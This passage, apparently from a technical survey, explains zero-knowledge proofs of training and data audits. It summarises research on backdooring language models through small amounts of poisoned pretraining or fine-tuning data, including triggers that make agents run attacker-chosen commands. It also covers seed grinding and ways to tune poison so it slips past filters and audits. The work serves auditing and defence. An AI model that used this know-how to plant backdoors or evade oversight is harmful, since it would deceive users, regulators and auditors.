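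The model's answers can also reveal poisoning. A weight of −0.043 would produce absurd answers in the first test on real patients, but a backdoor would go unnoticed unless one of those patients happened to match its trigger.

### How little poison a backdoor needs

Until recently, research on poisoning language models usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch.

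The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Training every combination with three random seeds produced 72 models.

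The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed. With 250 or 500, the rise was above 200 for every model size by the end of training, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

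Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. The poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without poison.

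The team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured right after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant, nor did they try to plant more complicated behaviour. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

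Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figures for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. A trigger made of rare characters was much less effective, reaching 10.5% on the largest model.

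Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger, the finished agents never issued the planted command.

However, the attack was weak with small amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues trained one model with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to cause gibberish. It issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-character trigger, compared with 20.0% for a model trained with 200 times as much poison. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for a crude backdoor but not for one that has to survive later training and produce a specific action.

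Evidence also conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison placed in public online discussions and meant to make models favour one named entity over another. Right after pretraining, the poison had roughly the same effect on models of every size. But after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, who tested bigger models and a different kind of behaviour, found the opposite trend. Neither result settles what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger, or in a small pricing model that is not a language model.

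### Why a tiny share matters to an auditor

A regulator might accept a dataset if the provider shows that 99.99% of it came from approved sources. For the largest of Souly and colleagues' datasets, the remaining 0.01% is 26 million tokens, enough for more than 15,000 documents of the length they used, or about 60 times as many as they needed. Lowering the unapproved share to 0.001% would still leave room for about six times as many as they needed.

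Measures of overall quality are no better. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupted. They compared the perplexity of poisoned models with that of matching clean ones and found that the relative increase approximately follows

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. In a simple theory a would be 2. Training on clean data takes the model to the bottom of a smooth valley, a small amount of poison shifts it sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a valley the height grows with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this with a model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, so that a learner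 cannot ignore extreme values without losing something. Depending on how the amount of data compares with the number of dimensions, a is then q/(q + 2) or 2 − 2/q, where a larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. For q = 2, these are 1/2 and 1.

Suppose a provider keeps the number of poisoned documents at 250 while the dataset grows twentyfold. The share ε falls by a factor of 20. The loss of quality falls by a factor of 400 if a is 2, by 20 if a is 1, and by about 4.5 if a is 1/2. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor kept working. An auditor who watches overall quality would therefore see a smaller loss as the dataset grows, even though the backdoor remains just as effective. Combining the two results is an extrapolation, because Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares and did not measure backdoors.

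Researchers designed the experiments with planted documents with an outside attacker in mind, but a provider that poisons its own data also needs only a small amount of poisoned data. It can keep nearly the whole dataset genuine, so the averages, group sizes and sources it reveals to the auditor almost exactly match those of an unpoisoned dataset. If the poison came from outside, the provider may submit a valid proof in good faith.

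### What the commitment makes possible later

Still, a good argument for proofs of training is that they commit the provider to one dataset. If anyone ever inspects that dataset, the provider is accountable for what is in it.

With a full proof of training, any poison that the provider uses in the proved run has to be among the committed records. Methods that need less computation do not ensure this. Some auditors' tools check the model for statistical traces of the declared data, which they can detect because language models briefly overfit to text they have just been trained on. As *Training Witnesses* (2026) points out, finding those traces does not show that the provider used nothing else, and such tools often miss undeclared additions.

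A *Merkle tree* is a convenient way to make the commitment. The provider hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes this for a training set of sound recordings. Changing a single label changes that record's hash and every hash above it, including the root, so anyone who saved the root can detect the change. The provider can post the root in a public log that allows additions but no edits. It can later show that a record was in the dataset by revealing the record and a few hashes, about 20 for a million records. An insurer would also mix a random value into each record's hash, as with a sealed bid.

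Suppose that two years after the audit, patients with an odd combination of billing codes complain that the insurer always rejects their claims, and a court orders the insurer to open its commitment. The insurer can't present a cleaned-up dataset, because it would not match the root. It also can't say that the model came from other data or that an engineer made a mistake during training, because its own proof rules out both. If it had committed to the data without proving the training, it could still make those excuses. Investigators can compare the suspicious records with the clinics' files and retrain the model without them. In the regression example, removing (3,−5) brings w back from −0.043 to 1, which shows how much damage that record did. An insurer that expects such an investigation has a reason not to poison its data.

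This only works if someone has both a reason to look and the power to open the data. If a backdoor's owner rarely uses it, nobody may ever have a reason to look. The records and the random values used in the commitments must also still exist, because nobody can open the commitments without them. Knowledge soundness shows that the provider held the records when it made the proof, but the provider could delete them the next day. An auditor can make storage a condition of the certificate, perhaps with a third party holding an encrypted copy.

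The opened dataset shows that the insurer trained on a false record, but not who wrote it, so blame is harder to settle than the facts of the training run. The insurer can claim that a clinic sent the record, whether the clinic deceived the insurer or the insurer invented the record.

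## What besides the data must be fixed before training starts?

A dataset does not determine a model, even if every record in it is true. Training also needs starting weights, an order for the examples, and settings such as the learning rate (*hyperparameters*). Someone must first turn the raw records into numbers. A program usually makes its random choices, including the starting weights and the order, by expanding one short random number, the *seed*.

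An accepted proof shows that h = Train(S, r) for some random choices r, but the provider may have picked r for its effect on h.

Suppose an insurer trains its one-weight cost model on two patients with one chronic condition each, who cost $2,000 and $4,000. It starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and takes one step per patient. The first patient moves w from 0 to 1 and the second moves it from 1 to 2.5, so the model predicts $2,500 per condition. Changing one choice at a time gives different models from the same two patients:

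| Change | Predicted cost | What the auditor cannot rule out if the insurer chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the $4,000 patient first | $2,000 | It picked the order for its effect on the model |
| Start at w = 4 | $3,500 | The starting weight already reflected other data |
| Use a learning rate of 0.1 | $580 | It picked settings that give the data little influence |
| Cap costs at $3,000 before training | $2,000 | The committed numbers misstate the raw records |

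A single choice usually matters less in a long training run, but a provider that controls the seed can try many seeds and keep the model it likes best, as in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

The public statement should include the hyperparameters. With a learning rate of 0, the provider could compute every step correctly and still end with the starting weights, so the proof would be worthless. In fixed-point arithmetic, a rate so small that every update rounds to 0 has the same effect. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a provider that changes a hyperparameter or reorders the updates cannot produce a valid proof. The auditor still has to judge whether the declared settings are sensible. Preprocessing needs its own proof, because a proof of training starts from the preprocessed data.

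### A backdoor without a bad record

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trainer can run a certain standard algorithm faithfully on honest data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. It covers a simple kind of classifier, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) planted undetectable backdoors in a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

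If an insurer used such a backdoor, a court that opened the commitment would find only true records, so honest data alone are not enough. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three remedies. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. These remedies suit a provider that only runs an agreed procedure. The problem is considerably harder if the provider also designs the procedure.

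### Taking the order out of the provider's hands

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, study proofs that a provider has removed someone's data from a model. They point out that a proof of training does not by itself stop the provider from choosing which examples go into each batch. With 1,024 records, one of which it has to leave out, the provider could choose from about 3.3 × 10²³ batches of ten. If public randomness sets the batches, the provider gets only 103 of them in each pass through the data.

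ZKAudit also applies verified randomness to an alphabetical list of commitments, so the provider can't choose the training order. Sorting alphabetically allows only one order for the list. Otherwise, the provider could rearrange it and get a different training order from the same random bits.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as the reason for fixing the order. But that work describes tampering with the random numbers that set a model's initial weights. To protect against this, an auditor should also require the provider to derive those weights from verified randomness.

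Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest using the root of a Merkle tree over the committed data as random bits when no source of verified randomness is available. The provider hashes the root repeatedly to get more bits. This needs no outside service, but it assumes that the hash function behaves like a *random oracle*, which gives a fresh random answer to every new input.

Even with a perfect hash function, the provider can compute the root before publishing anything. If it dislikes the resulting order, it can change one bill by a cent and get a new root. It does not even have to touch the data, since a new random value inside one of the commitments also changes the root. Cryptographers call this *grinding*. If a share p of all roots has some property the provider wants, the chance of finding at least one such root in k tries is

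1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the insurer wants a particular record to be among the last 0.1% that training visits. Trying one root gives it a 0.1% chance, trying 1,000 gives it 63%, and trying 5,000 gives it more than 99%. With a million records, each new tree takes about a million hashes, so an ordinary computer could try 5,000 roots within hours. If the insurer can judge an order only by training a model on it, it needs a training run for every try. That would be feasible for a small pricing model, but not for a large language model.

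Blockchain designers have the same problem when they pick at random who may add the next block. Many systems take the random bits from the state of the chain, and *Private Attacks in Longest Chain Proof-of-stake Protocols with Single Secret Leader Elections* (2021) describes how an attacker can try different blocks until the bits favour it. *Winning the Caucus Race* (2018) argues that no purely private source of randomness seems able to prevent this. It proposes using public randomness and having participants commit before they can see it.

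### Beacons and joint seeds

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that releases new random values at set times. An insurer and a regulator could use one as follows:

1. The insurer publishes the commitment com_S to its data, along with the architecture, the hyperparameters and the number of steps.
2. Both sides wait for the beacon value b at a time they agreed on beforehand.
3. The insurer computes seed = H(com_S, settings, b), where H is a hash function, and expands the seed into the starting weights and the order.
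4. It trains the model, and the proof covers this derivation as well as the training steps.

The insurer cannot know which version of its data would give a favourable order until b appears, and by then it can no longer change the data. To try 1,000 versions, it would have to register 1,000 commitments, so the auditor should accept only one per model.

The insurer could still look at the seed, report a broken disk and ask to start again. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) describes a similar attack on beacons, *selective abort*, in which the party that computes the values discards those it dislikes. If half of all seeds would suit the insurer, one restart raises its chance of getting such a seed from 1/2 to 3/4, and three restarts raise it to 15/16. The auditor should record abandoned runs and allow very few.

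Someone also has to run the beacon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one, but users have to trust the institute. *Bitcoin Beacon* (2016) examines taking random bits from Bitcoin's public ledger instead, where anyone can check them. But if an attacker controls a share p of the computing power behind Bitcoin and is willing to lose money indefinitely, no method can extract even one bit with a bias below p/12. For an attacker with 24% of the power, that is two percentage points.

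The insurer and the auditor can also make a seed together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and they combine them bit by bit with exclusive-or, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if at least one of them chose at random. However, whoever reveals last can see the result first and, if they dislike it, claim that a system failure destroyed their number. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls this attack hitting the reset button. One remedy is a deposit that a party loses if it does not reveal. Another is a time-lock, which means each party locks its number in a puzzle that takes at least an hour to solve. If all parties have to reveal within five minutes, nobody can solve a puzzle before the deadline, but the others can recover a missing number later.

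Training with differential privacy requires keeping the added noise secret, because anyone who knows it can subtract it. The provider can keep its own random number secret and prove in zero knowledge that it generated the noise by combining the number it committed to with the auditor's.

Wang and colleagues use a *verifiable random function*. The provider has a secret key that turns any input into a random-looking output, and others can check the output with a matching public key. The provider cannot choose the output for a given key and input, but can compute it ahead of time. If the provider knows the order before choosing its data, it can arrange the data to suit, and if it has already chosen the data, it can try different keys. The provider should therefore put both the data and the key on record before a fresh input, such as a beacon value, arrives.

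### An early seed protocol and its tests

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for an auditor to check what data a model was trained on without repeating the whole run. The auditor sees the data, the code and the checkpoints, so the method keeps nothing secret from the auditor. The provider has to use the seed

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand),

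where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings together, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the provider chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order.

The researchers wanted to stop a provider from inventing a false training history for a finished model, which it might do by designing fake examples that push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular step. With this seed, changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated order of examples, so the provider can't know what the weights will be when training reaches a fake example. But the protocol does not prevent a provider from picking a seed it likes. It includes s_rand so that providers can run several experiments, and this alone allows about 4.3 billion seeds for the same data.

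To check whether a run really used the declared data, Choi and colleagues measured how well a model had memorised a text d:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d.

The loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts a text. If the loss averages 3.2 on texts the model has not seen and is 3.0 on d, then M is 0.2. The team trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. It also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. On average, memorisation of a stretch of training text was highest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on it, and then faded.

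An auditor can therefore take a small sample of the declared data and check whether each stretch of the data had a detectable effect on the right checkpoint. Checking a 1% sample takes an estimated 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training. In the GPT-2 experiments, such tests exposed a history spliced together from two runs and another with invented checkpoints. They also gave a warning when the provider had secretly skipped 5% or more of a stretch.

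Undeclared additions were harder to find. The researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to a single stretch of training. The memorisation test missed these additions because an auditor can only test texts it knows about. However, the additions made the weights change more than usual between two checkpoints, and retraining that stretch confirmed that something was wrong.

Choi and colleagues warn that smaller additions in a few places would go undetected and that their method cannot detect backdoors. Each stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was about 25 million. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would make up less than 0.1% of one stretch.

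### What comes with the starting weights

Many providers start from a public pretrained model, as ZKAudit permits, because training from scratch costs much more. The proof then covers only the later training. If the earlier data was poisoned, the new model can inherit the poison, as Hu and colleagues' agents did. A proof of training for their clean later stage would have been valid, and even an inspector who read all the committed data would have found nothing wrong.

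If training starts from a public model, the auditor can download the same file and compare its hash with the one in the proof, and other people may also have examined the model. But the auditor should find out who published it, because a provider could prepare its own model, release it under another name and then start training from it.

If the provider may keep its starting weights secret, it can start from a finished model already trained on any data it likes. Choi and colleagues note that a provider can easily fake a training history by declaring its final weights to be the initial ones. A statistical test of whether the starting weights look random does not prevent such attacks, because a provider can make prepared weights pass it. Recomputing the starting weights from an agreed seed is stricter, because every number has to match.

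A provider could still try many seeds, hoping that one produces a model it already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an infeasible number of tries for most deep networks, because different starting points lead to very different final weights. The argument does not apply to linear models, which end up at nearly the same weights from any starting point.

An auditor could follow the history further back if the maker of the public model had also proved its training. The final commitment in the first proof would then be the starting commitment in the second. None of the systems described earlier could produce such a chain for a frontier language model.

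### When "no other data were used" follows

A regulator may want to know that an insurer used only the records it was allowed to use. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI companies. The trust would similarly need to know that a company had used only the trust's data.

Chan and colleagues suggest using data poisoning as a test. The trust would plant secret question-and-answer pairs in the data and later ask the finished model the questions. Right answers would show that the company had used the trust's data, but it could have used other data as well. To rule that out, they would check the training history from a random start to the final weights, using the checkpoints the company saved.

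With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the claim "no other data were used" requires all of the following:

- The starting weights came from a seed that the provider did not control, or earlier proofs trace them back to such a start.
- The proofs cover every update, and each begins with the weights that the previous one produced.
- Nothing else brought outside data into the run.
- The model in use is the one in the final commitment.

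The third condition, which is the easiest to overlook, concerns how the committed data was produced. An insurer might run its patients' X-rays through a network that someone else trained on millions of other images, and commit only to the resulting numbers. Or it might secretly train a first model on records it has no right to use, then commit to that model's risk scores for the permitted patients as labels. The proved run would use only the committed dataset, but the forbidden records would still influence the final model through the scores. To rule this out, the auditor has to know where the labels came from.

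### Whether the commitment came first

The proof-of-training relation contains no dates. Suppose a regulator announces in June that it will examine pricing models. An insurer trains several new models in July, keeps the one that looks best, commits to its data in August and presents that model as the one it has used since January. The proof is still valid because the committed data do produce the committed weights.

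A dated entry in a public log shows that the commitment existed by a certain day. If the seed also depends on a beacon value released after that day, the provider cannot have done the proved run before the release, because nobody knew the seed, so the commitment came before the training. A seed taken from the Merkle root shows only that the provider fixed the data before training, and gives no date for either step. Neither kind of seed can show this order for a proof like that of Tan and colleagues, because the best weights for the data do not depend on a seed and the insurer could have found them at any time.

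Taking the seed from a beacon prevents the provider from tampering with the random choices, but it does not protect against poisoned data. Before committing, the insurer can train as many trial models as it likes with its own seeds and find out which planted records work in almost any order. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random, and the backdoors still worked.

### Could other data have produced the same weights?

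Thudi and colleagues concluded in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that two datasets with no record in common can produce almost identical weights. The weights alone therefore do not show which data a provider used, which raised the worry that a provider could train on forbidden records and then claim the model came from a harmless dataset.

Later work suggests this is hard. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, concluded that a careful auditor who recomputes the training steps can detect the existing forgeries. They conjecture that making an exact forgery from valid training examples is computationally infeasible, but the question remains open. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, concluded that, under certain assumptions about the model and data,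 data points that can stand in for a given one are extremely rare.

A provider has less room to cheat under a full proof of training than under an audit that recomputes steps on different hardware, because the auditor has to tolerate small errors, whereas a proof in fixed-point arithmetic requires the weights to match exactly. If the provider also had to commit to its data before the release of the beacon value that sets the data order and starting weights, it would have had to forge any records without knowing either.

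Near-copies of a record remain a problem. If a patient asks the insurer to delete a record and the dataset contains a near-copy, that copy can have nearly the same effect on the model, whatever the training order. Wang and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof that flags such records by comparing the updates they cause. They leave open what the insurer should do with a flagged record, since it may belong to another patient who never asked for deletion.

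## Which facts about the training data can be proved without showing the data?

With ZKAudit's audit functions, a provider can answer questions about its committed records without revealing them. For a function F with answer y, the provider proves this relation:

- Public: the commitments com_S and com_h, the function F and the answer y.
- Hidden: the dataset S, the weights h and the random values inside the commitments.
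- Check: the commitments open to S and h, and y = F(S, h).

The audit function F can be any computation. An auditor could even ask for the whole dataset, though Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the provider may then decline to take part. The one-time setup works for every F, so the auditor can choose new questions after the provider has committed.

An accepted proof leaves practically no doubt about y. People make mistakes when they put y into ordinary language. If a photographer learns that no record has the same hash as their photograph, they will probably conclude that the provider did not use the photograph, which is a much stronger claim.

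### Exact copies

The provider can use the Merkle tree described earlier to prove that a record is in the dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also describes a private version of this proof, in which the provider proves that it knows a record and a path to the published root without revealing which record it is.

The provider can prove that an item is absent by using a tree in which each item's hash determines its place. The bits of the hash give the path from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. If the path for a photograph leads to an empty branch, the photograph is not in the tree.

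*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) tested proofs of presence and absence on 50,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. With a 256-bit hash function, the proof for ten absent images contained 147 hashes and took about 1 millisecond to check. The proof for ten present images contained 2,530 hashes and took 79 milliseconds. These sizes fit the kind of tree described above. With 50,000 items, a path usually reaches an empty branch after about 16 steps, while the path to an actual item can run through all 256 bits.

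Every answer in these tests was correct, whereas the best method for guessing from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data was 63.7% accurate. But a provider could hide an item by storing it in the wrong place, so the proof of training should also check that every record is in the position determined by its hash.

The perfect score applies only to exact copies. Sun and Zhang took their absent images from CIFAR-10's separate test set and did not try altered copies of training images. Changing one pixel of an image produces an unrelated hash, so a photographer whose picture the provider cropped or compressed before training would receive a valid proof that the original was absent. The same would happen to a novelist whose book the provider had paraphrased, or a patient whose bill the insurer had rounded to the nearest dollar.

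Insurance records are also harder to keep private than photographs. Sun and Zhang rely on nobody being able to recover data from its hash, but a record with only a few fields is easy to guess and check against its hash. The insurer can prevent this by mixing a random value into each hash, but then the record alone no longer determines the path through the tree.

The provider can instead compare the patient's record q with every committed record x inside a zero-knowledge proof. The records are encoded as numbers modulo a prime, so q differs from x exactly when q − x has an inverse, a number that gives 1 when multiplied by q − x. The provider supplies the inverses as hidden inputs, and the proof checks the multiplications. This hides the other records, but the amount of computation grows with the size of the dataset.

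### Similar works

ZKAudit's copyright audit checks whether the training data contains works that resemble the claimant's. A neural network turns every training image into a list of numbers, called *features*, that describes its content. The provider proves that each list is sufficiently different from the list for the claimant's image. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost at $108 for 1,020 flower photographs. At that rate, auditing a million images would cost more than $100,000. A provider that expected many claimants could commit to the features once and then prove only the comparisons.

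Suppose the features are two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) for the claimant's photograph and (0.8, 0.6) for a training image. One common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The image counts as too similar if the auditor sets the limit at 0.9, but it passes if the limit is 0.97, and the provider can then truthfully prove that the dataset contains nothing similar to the claimant's work.

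The result therefore depends on the limit and on how the network measures similarity. Two photographers' pictures of the same sunflower may have nearly identical features even if neither photographer copied the other. Conversely, a provider that knows the network can keep making small changes to a copied image and recomputing its features until the copy passes. The audit supports only the claim that no image scored above the limit on that network, and a court would have to decide whether an image infringes copyright.

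### Counts and group shares

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also describe a demographic audit, which assigns each item to a group and proves summary statistics, such as each group's share of the data. It again cost $108, because the proof requires the same kind of computation as the copyright audit. They ran it on the flower photographs, which have no demographic groups, so the test measured the audit's cost but not its accuracy.

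If a classifier assigns people to groups, its errors end up in the proved numbers. Suppose 10% of the people in a dataset belong to a minority, and the classifier recognises 80% of them but also puts 10% of everyone else in the group. The proved share is then 0.10·0.80 + 0.90·0.10 = 17%. The provider has counted the classifier's labels correctly, but the proved share is 7 percentage points too high.

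Counting is simpler if each record already states its group. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, every record in the Merkle tree includes its source and licence. Each record belongs to bins, such as a language or a class of answers, and the provider can prove that one pass through the data used no more records from any bin than its quota allows. An insurer could use this to show that no more than 5% of its training examples came from any one clinic. However, the proof would count each record under the clinic listed in its source field, even if that entry was false.

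In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) studied how a provider could show that a group makes up a required share of its data. They had in mind a draft US bill that would have made companies track how representative their data were, and the proposed EU AI Act, which called for datasets with "appropriate statistical properties".

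Their cryptographic method uses two servers run by different companies. The provider splits every number into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. For example, 37 could become 81 and 56, which add up to 137, or 37 modulo 100. The servers count the group's members without either server seeing a record. They then train the model together from the same shares, so the provider cannot pass the count with one dataset and train on another.

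The count needed only about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic. Training took 18 to 35 minutes and needed 229 to 1,438 gigabytes, although the models were small. A zero-knowledge proof of training would make this second step unnecessary, because it already ties the model to the committed data. Duddu and colleagues considered that such proofs required too much computation for neural networks at the time.

The method assumes that the servers follow the instructions and do not pool their shares. The provider and the auditor cannot simply take the servers' places, because the provider could cheat. Each side holds one bit, and the final yes-or-no answer is the exclusive-or of the two, so a provider that knows its data fall short can flip its own bit and turn "no" into "yes". Protocols that prevent this exist, but they need far more computing resources.

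Duddu and colleagues also tried to infer the share from the finished weights. The auditor trains a thousand models on datasets with known shares, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's first layer. This method requires the weights, which an auditor with only a commitment does not have. It also worked poorly for balanced datasets. In one test on census data, women had to make up 30% to 50% of the people in the training set. With false acceptances limited to 5%, the method accepted only 12% of the models that met this requirement.

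A dataset with the correct share of women can still be unrepresentative in other ways. For example, an insurer could choose only women with unusually low medical costs. Duddu and colleagues regard balanced data as necessary for a fair model but not sufficient.

### Distribution tests

An auditor can compare several shares at once by testing whether whole distributions match. In *HOLMES*, Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023) built a system for organisations, such as banks, that want to train a model together without showing one another their data. Each organisation uses zero-knowledge proofs to convince the others that its data pass agreed tests. The tests cover the range, average and spread of a column, the number of records in each category, and combinations of several columns.

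Checking an average illustrates how this works. Suppose three patients cost 1, 2 and 4 thousand dollars, and the insurer claims an average of 2.33. It stores the average as the whole number 233 and proves that

3·233 ≤ 100·(1 + 2 + 4) < 3·234.

Since 699 ≤ 700 < 702, the claim is correct to two decimal places. The proof involves one sum and two comparisons, and the individual costs stay hidden.

Combinations of columns are harder because there are so many. In a bank's marketing data, age, job, marital status and education gave 37,500 possible combinations. A simple proof would have to touch all 37,500 counters for every record to hide which combination the record belongs to. HOLMES instead gives each combination a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds up the signs of all the records. It does this with 200 sets of signs and compares each sum with the one the reference distribution would give.

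For example, suppose two categories should contain 50 records each but contain 60 and 40. The differences are 10 and −10, so the squared distance is 100 + 100 = 200. Multiplying both differences by the same sign and adding them gives 0. Using opposite signs gives 20 or −20, whose square is 400. The average of the squares over all four choices of signs is 200, the exact squared distance. Averaging over the 200 sets of signs therefore gives a good estimate, and the work in the proof no longer grows with the number of combinations.

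Testing 82,376 records from two simulated banks took 29 seconds, including 22 seconds for the four-column test. The proofs are interactive, so they convince only the parties that take part.

HOLMES also suits an audit because every organisation must load its data before anyone reveals the tests. An organisation that dislikes the tests and fakes a network failure must resume later with the same data. A provider can still prepare for obvious tests, but it cannot change its data to suit a test after learning what the test is.

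The tests were not very sensitive to small changes. Chang and colleagues changed values in simulated data by 1, one value at a time. The data failed tests of the distribution over categories once about 5% of the records were corrupted, tests of the average at about 10%, and the test of the spread at about 13%. The tests would probably detect larger changes at lower percentages. But backdoors like those of Souly and colleagues need far less than 1% of the data, and a poisoner can choose changes that don't affect the tested statistics. Luck and colleagues found that data forged to make a model pass an audit also passed standard tests of whether the training and audit data came from the same distribution.

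A test that looks only at the features of each record cannot detect false labels. Consider two datasets that an insurer could use to train a model to approve or deny claims:

| Number of conditions | Label in dataset A | Label in dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Deny |
| 2 | Approve | Deny |
| 3 | Deny | Approve |
| 4 | Deny | Approve |

Any test of the number of conditions alone gives the same result for both datasets, yet models trained on them would make opposite decisions. Testing more columns, such as age and diagnosis, would not help if those columns were also identical. Counting the labels would not help either, because both datasets contain two approvals and two denials. As with the shuffled costs earlier, the auditor has to test features and labels together, which requires reference data with labels it knows are correct. Even then, a hundred flipped labels among a million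 records would hardly change the result.

HOLMES leaves the choice of tests to its users. Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to determine which tests an application needs. An auditor cannot simply ask for every possible test, because each answer reveals something about the data. An auditor could find a hidden percentage to the nearest whole number in about seven questions by repeatedly asking whether an average is below some value. Chang and colleagues suggest a fixed list of permitted tests or a limit on how many anyone may request.

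### The verdict of a content filter

The provider can also run a filter on the records and prove the result, without comparing the dataset with a reference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include this in their proposed design for frontier training. Before training, the developer would name a public classifier and promise that it flags at most a certain share of the data. During training, the developer would open randomly chosen records inside a zero-knowledge proof, run the classifier on them within the proof, and use the result to estimate the share for the whole dataset.

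The Hoeffding bound says how many records such an estimate needs. To get within a distance ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

records. For an error of at most one percentage point with 90% confidence, this gives 14,979, whether the dataset contains a million records or a billion. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used a sample of the same size to audit a film recommender, at a cost of $10.59.

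A random sample of 14,979 documents is precise enough to enforce a limit of, say, 3% on violent text, but far too coarse to detect poisoning. If 250 of ten million documents are poisoned, the sample has a 69% chance of containing none of them. Even if it contains one and the classifier recognises it, the flagged share is still far below any limit measured in percent.

The provider could run the filter on every record, which removes the sampling error but not the filter's errors. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmful documents and the filter catches 95% of them. The provider deletes those 950, commits to the remaining data and proves that the filter flags nothing in it. The proof is correct even though 50 harmful documents remain.

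A filter's 5% miss rate applies only to documents written without the filter in mind. A provider that wants to plant poison can run a public filter privately and rewrite each document until it passes, so the filter misses all of them. The auditor could keep the filter secret until the provider has committed to its training data, as HOLMES does with its tests. This would work better with a new filter than with a well-known one, which the provider could have tried in advance. Measuring how often filters and other detectors catch poison in practice requires someone who can inspect the data.

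### The claim that a proof can rule out poisoning

Sun and Zhang wrote in 2023 that their protocol lets a model's owner prove that its training data are "free from poisoning attacks". Their three-page paper proposes putting statistical tests and data-cleaning methods inside a zero-knowledge proof. A trusted verifier, such as a government agency, would check the proof and endorse the commitments to the data and the model. Copyright owners could then ask whether particular works were in the endorsed dataset.

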